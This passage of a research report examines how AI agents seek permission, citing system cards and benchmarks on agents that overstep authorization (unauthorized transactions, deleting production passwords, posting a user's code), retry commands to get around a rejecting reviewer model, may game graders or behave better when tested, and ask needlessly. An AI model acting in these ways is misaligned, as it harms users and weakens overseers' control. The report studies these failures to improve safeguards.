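The environment can block a listed action until the ledger contains an approval, instead of scoring consent afterwards. Asking then becomes necessary for success, so an ordinary outcome reward can train the agent to ask. Claude Code's permission prompts work in much the same way for real users. But an agent trained this way may attempt the action and rely on the software to ask, which is dangerous if another product has no such check. It may also look for a way around the block.

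OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which some models looked for a way around a block. In Codex, a second model called Auto-review can reject a risky command. After a rejection, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 5% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, mostly by retrying a similar command. The newer GPT-6 Astra never did. When the barrier was a warning in the work environment, such as an access-denied error, Sol looked for another route in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of those situations had low stakes.

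A language model that grades the whole run can judge actions and wordings that no rule anticipated, but it makes mistakes. OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 describes a test of a monitor that reads the work of the company's internal coding agents and rates misaligned behavior by severity. The monitor rated 97.6% of clearly serious cases correctly, but only 69% of borderline ones. OpenAI doesn't describe the monitor as a training reward, but its accuracy on borderline cases still matters for training because disputes about consent often depend on what the user's words covered. An agent rewarded by such a grader can also learn to write requests that the grader scores highly, whether or not the user understands them.

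Commercial agents present a similar choice. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, finds that these agents tend to offer AI guardrails as the only alternative to constant permission requests, and that users can't always control the guardrails.

### What OpenAI trains its agents to do

OpenAI's rules treat missing details and consequential actions differently. The Model Spec is the company's published description of how its models should behave. The October 2025 version tells the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate" (OpenAI, 2025). It also tells the assistant to control side effects to limit the damage from its own errors. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, says that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully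 controlling their real-world effects. An agent following these rules would often guess a missing detail but still stop before an irreversible step.

OpenAI has used confirmations since its early computer-using agents. In January 2025, its *Operator System Card* listed confirmation prompts before critical actions among the safeguards for Operator, an agent that works through a screen, cursor and keyboard. By GPT-5.5, OpenAI was training the model to follow a written confirmation policy. OpenAI sets the rules for high-risk actions, and developers can add their own for other cases. The policy is in the model's instructions, so OpenAI can change it without retraining the model.

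GPT-5.5 scored 1.00 on confirmation for financial transactions, 0.98 on confirmation for high-stakes communication and 0.94 on confirmations in general. The older GPT-5.2 had almost the same scores. The card doesn't define these scores, so it isn't clear whether they penalize needless requests.

OpenAI also trained its agents to undo their own changes while leaving a simulated user's work intact. A program can compute this kind of reward by comparing the files before and after, without judging consent. The task is still hard. On difficult long runs, GPT-5.5 scored 0.57 for preserving the user's work, up from 0.53 for GPT-5.4.

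For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports the percentage of unwanted outcomes from agents' actions in simulated workplaces, with and without the confirmation policy in the prompt (see table). The tasks had ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but each could be done safely.

| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
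| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Private data sent out | 14.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Unauthorized message | 12.9 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Destructive action | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

For Sol, the policy prevented four fifths of the unauthorized transactions, so written instructions can greatly reduce overstepping in a model prone to it. Astra was already more careful without the policy and gained little from it. This is consistent with OpenAI's statement that it trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions and that its training penalizes unauthorized ones. But the two models differ in many other ways, and OpenAI doesn't report results for a version of Astra trained without those penalties or explain in the card how they work.

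These figures measure harmful results. An agent could lower them by asking permission before every click or by abandoning the task, and the table doesn't show how often either happened.

The size of Astra's improvement depends on the comparison. OpenAI says in its product announcement that Astra produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than Sol, and 74.7% less often than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, on an internal benchmark of difficult business tasks. OpenAI used this benchmark during Astra's training, so it may have influenced the model's development. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Astra's lead over Sol in realistic workplaces is only two- to threefold. That is correct for the default setup, where both models have the confirmation policy (8.0% for Sol and 3.0% for Astra). Without the policy, the lead is more than fivefold.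 The post also says Astra may recognize tests and behave better in them. If so, its rate of unauthorized actions could be higher in ordinary use than in these tests.

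## Whether agents ask permission before they act

Several benchmarks from 2026 measure how often agents seek approval and how often they exceed their instructions. The benchmarks test finished models, so they don't show which part of training causes this behavior.

### Judging a proposed action

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) includes 156 short scenarios about files, calendars, messages, purchases, posts and code. Each has a user's instruction, some context and one proposed tool call. The model must choose whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse, so the benchmark counts permission requests separately from information questions.

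The scenarios include 48 matched pairs, 12 for each of four features. The two versions in a pair are meant to differ only in that feature. Ten models judged every scenario five times, and three computer-science students labeled the scenarios independently. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of "act" responses from the first version to the second.

| Feature | First version → second version | Ten models | Majority of annotators |
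|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | User requested the action → requested something narrower | −78 to −100 | −8 |
| Stakes | A mistake costs little → costs a lot | 0 to −65 | −10 |
| Reversibility | User can undo the action → can't undo it | −17 to −63 | −10 |
| Visibility | Other people won't see the result → will see it | +2 to −17 | 0 |

The models almost always stopped choosing to act when the user hadn't requested the action. In one pair, the proposed call moves a meeting to 3 PM. When the user had only asked for a list of calendar conflicts, every model no longer chose to make the change, but most of the three student annotators still would have. Three annotators are too few to show whether the models are too strict or the annotators too relaxed.

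The results for stakes and reversibility are less reliable, because 13 of those 24 pairs also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. Without the flawed pairs, the effect of higher stakes shrank from 42 to 12 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and grew from 65 to 100 points for Claude Opus 4.8.

### Agreement and wording

A common way to score such a test is to count how often a model agrees with the annotators. The ten models agreed with the majority label on 51% to 73% of scenarios. To show how little agreement can mean, Pochampally wrote a keyword rule after seeing the scenarios. An agent following the rule asks for a fact if the text contains certain phrases about missing information, asks for permission if certain risk words appear outside the instruction, and otherwise acts. The rule agreed with the annotators on 69% of scenarios, more often than eight of the models did.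 But its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs, while the models' behavior moved in the intended direction in 22 to 34.

A model can change its decisions more often without making better ones. The annotators' votes moved in the intended direction in only 20 pairs, fewer than any model's decisions did. One reason is that most annotators already opposed acting in 90% of the low-stakes versions, so raising the stakes could change little. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the annotators more than any other model, yet its behavior didn't change in any stakes pair. If it asked in both versions, it was mostly doing what the annotators would have done.

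The annotators also disagreed with one another. They were unanimous on 79 scenarios and had no majority on seven. Their agreement on whether to act at all was 0.54, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their majority labels included only one refusal, so the benchmark can't measure whether models refuse at the right times.

A model's ask rate can also depend heavily on how the tester phrases the question. Pochampally presented 48 of the scenarios in five equivalent formats, including one with the options in varied order and one with no options. The share of "act" responses shifted by as much as 52.5 points for GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight OpenAI model, but by only 4.2 points for Claude Opus 4.8.

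### From judging to acting

Pochampally then gave the models the same 48 scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. The models no longer saw a proposed action, but they could still stop and ask the user. The table gives percentages, and its last two columns cover the 29 scenarios for which the paper compares judgments with tool calls.

| Model | Asked permission when judging | Asked permission with tools | Chose to act when judging | Called the proposed tool |
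|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47.5 | 4.2 | 45.5 | 81.4 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.0 | 6.7 | 61.4 | 78.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.5 | 20.0 | 64.1 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.6 | 14.6 | 64.8 | 60.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 23.4 | 5.7 | 62.6 | 84.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.3 | 16.3 | 68.3 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.2 | 15.8 | 72.4 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17.5 | 12.5 | 69.7 | 62.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.8 | 4.6 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
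| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.0 | 0.4 | 68.8 | 77.1 |

Every model asked less often when it had tools. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of cases without tools but only 4.2% with them, mostly going ahead without asking. Two reviewers from Pochampally's lab judged that about 95% of the sampled calls to the proposed tool did what the proposed action would have done, so the models weren't usually choosing a safer action instead of asking.

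Models that ask less often don't always overstep more often. Five of the ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, called the tool less often than they had chosen to act when judging. With tools, a model can also finish by explaining something to the user. For example, if the user asked only for calendar conflicts, the model can list them without changing anything or asking for permission.

The results show that a developer can't estimate how often an agent will ask permission by having it judge proposed actions. The experiment doesn't show why the models asked less often in the tool test. The judging test lists asking for permission as one of four options, which may prompt a model to consider it, while the tool test's instructions never mention permission. The tool test also requires the model to construct the action itself.

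When models asked, they generally respected the answer. Pochampally replied "Yes, go ahead with that action" to 227 questions. Of these, 120 were simple requests for permission, and the model took the action after 117 of them. The other questions also concerned timing, alternatives or missing facts, and a plain "yes" often didn't resolve them. In a separate test with written policies, no model took the action in the 268 runs where the reply was a refusal.

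Models also do well when someone writes down exactly what needs approval. In one set of cases, for example, a policy might let the agent reschedule a meeting if every attendee is an employee, unless the meeting is in a protected time slot. GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 97.3% to 100% on this set, where the score is the average of a model's accuracy when it should act and its accuracy when it should ask. None attempted an unauthorized action. The three models also chose correctly every time at 17 decision points adapted from τ-bench's retail tasks.

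These tests put the rule and all the relevant facts in a short prompt and required a single decision, which is easier than following a rule throughout a long run. Still, the results suggest that the models can follow permission rules and that the main difficulty is inferring what a vague instruction allows.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

DelegationBench uses invented situations, whereas Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built the 286 tasks of AuthorizationBench from 44 documented cases in which an agent did something its user hadn't authorized. In one task, the user wants the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and the agent oversteps by posting the user's code there. In every task, the tools allow the unauthorized action, but the agent can complete the task without it.

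The researchers ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, for 6,864 runs. Agents took an unauthorized action in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations. Raising the reasoning effort made almost no difference overall. The tasks deliberately put pressure on the agent, so these rates don't estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary use. They also exclude any unauthorized action that the researchers hadn't listed in advance.

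Of the 6,327 runs that completed the task, 1,209 (19.1%) included an unauthorized action. An outcome reward based only on completion would have given those 1,209 runs the maximum score.

Agents that consulted the simulated user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area. This doesn't prove that asking prevented the overstepping, since agents may ask more on tasks where the limits are easier to see. The consultations also include questions about missing facts, not just requests for permission. And the simulated user refuses every unauthorized action the agent proposes, which real users may not do.

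Agents overstepped about as often when the unauthorized action would cause direct harm (17.9%) as when it wouldn't (20.8%). *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in software infrastructure work. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 kinds of task, such as deleting an old branch of code or rolling back a release. Each has 32 versions of the instruction, which vary in how clearly they state the action and identify the target, and in whether a mistake would affect a contained test system or shared production systems. The agents ran with confirmation prompts turned off, so only their own judgment could stop them.

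Agents asked more often when the target was less clear, but greater potential damage barely reduced how often they acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on production systems. Ji and colleagues suggest that an unclear target gives the agent an obvious question to ask, such as which branch to delete, while a dangerous action may leave no fact to ask about. In this report's terms, the agents asked information questions but seldom made permission requests.

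The table shows the share of runs that ended with a question, with the correct action and nothing more, or with an overstep, meaning that the agent changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary. (OpenCode is an open-source coding agent.)

| Product and model | Asked | Acted correctly | Overstepped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.5% | 21.4% | 27.0% |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.3% | 19.8% | 27.9% |
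| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 31.8% | 15.5% | 32.6% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 10.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 1.7% | 36.8% | 46.3% |

The paper's abstract gives overstepping as 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, but those figures cover only the runs in which the agent acted.

DeepSeek-v4 asked the least and overstepped the most, but asking reduces overstepping only in runs where the agent would otherwise overstep. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode and overstepped equally often. Nearly half of its extra questions replaced correct actions, and the rest replaced stopping without asking.

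*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 500 harmless requests. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy up a folder that contains obvious junk and the only copy of some production passwords. A careful agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest, but Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted everything.

On this benchmark, called OverEager, the product mattered more than the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, an open-source agent that Qu and colleagues describe as asking before it continues. Across three models, the rates were 0.2% to 4.5% in OpenHands and 5.4% to 27.7% in the other three products. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks, so its lower rates didn't come from doing less work. However, the products also differ in their instructions and tools, and the OpenHands figures exclude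 runs that timed out, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of asking.

The researchers also ran a pilot with 76 pairs of prompts in Claude Code, where removing the statement of what the user had authorized raised overstepping by 12 to 17 points, depending on the model. For the model with the 17-point rise, the effect was only 2.6 points in the full benchmark, where other aspects of the tasks also varied. A clear statement of scope probably helps, but the pilot exaggerates how much. The scoring program also flags too many runs. In a check of 50 runs, a human reviewer disagreed with about a quarter of its flags.

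*SNARE* (2026), a follow-up that builds scenarios specifically to provoke this behavior, found it in about 19.5% of harmless tasks over 10,000 runs.

### What people do with the requests

A permission request protects users only if they read it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. By August, users accepted 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

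A careful reviewer might approve nearly every command because most are harmless, so a high approval rate isn't by itself evidence of carelessness. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8% of the actions agents took through the company's programming interface appeared irreversible.

An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence. Partway through a coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated alternative to the prompts blocked 89% of the same commands.

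Anthropic published these results to support making that check the default. The testers may also have been less careful than ordinary users because their own projects weren't at risk. The decline over a session could partly reflect differences between testers who saw many prompts and those who saw few. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) agrees that people can't be expected to review constant prompts safely, but wants more independent evidence for the company's claim that the check also resists malicious instructions hidden in outside content.

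Inattention greatly reduces the value of a request. Let q be the probability that the user wouldn't want the action, L the loss if it goes ahead anyway, d the probability that the user notices the problem, and c the cost of the interruption. If users approve every action they do want, asking is worthwhile when

q × d × L > c

Suppose q is 1%. If the user notices every problem, asking permission is worthwhile when the loss would be more than 100 times as bad as the interruption. The loss has to be more than 735 times as bad if d is 13.6%, as in the experiment, and more than 2,000 times as bad if d is 5%. A user who clicks without reading also spends less time on each request, which lowers the last two thresholds somewhat.

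Approval also becomes weak evidence that an action is safe. If 1% of commands are dangerous and the user rejects 13.6% of those, then 0.87% of the approved commands are still dangerous, only slightly less than the original 1%.

Each needless request can make later ones less useful. Suppose a session includes five dangerous commands. If the agent asks only about those and the user catches 17% of them, the user stops 0.85 dangerous commands on average. If the agent first asks about 50 harmless commands and the user, now less attentive, catches only 5% of the dangerous ones, the average falls to 0.25. A fixed training penalty for each request doesn't account for this loss of attention. A simulated user who reads every request carefully also makes asking look more protective than it would be with people.

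Experienced users tend to stop reviewing every step. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. But interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of the agent's turns to about 9%. Experienced users seem to watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. This helps with a bad code edit, but it may be too late if the agent has already deleted a database.

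Claude also stops to consult the user. In the same research, 11% of its stops were to seek approval before an action and 35% were to offer a choice between approaches. Another Claude model classified the reasons for stopping, and the figures don't show whether Claude stopped at the right moments.

Since August 14, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team subscriptions have used the automated check by default. When the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer approach or asks the user, so people see fewer requests. Users also seem to give more thought to larger decisions. According to Anthropic, they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests to run a single command. But users may reject many of those plans because of their design rather than safety, and a plan they approve may not mention a command that later does damage.
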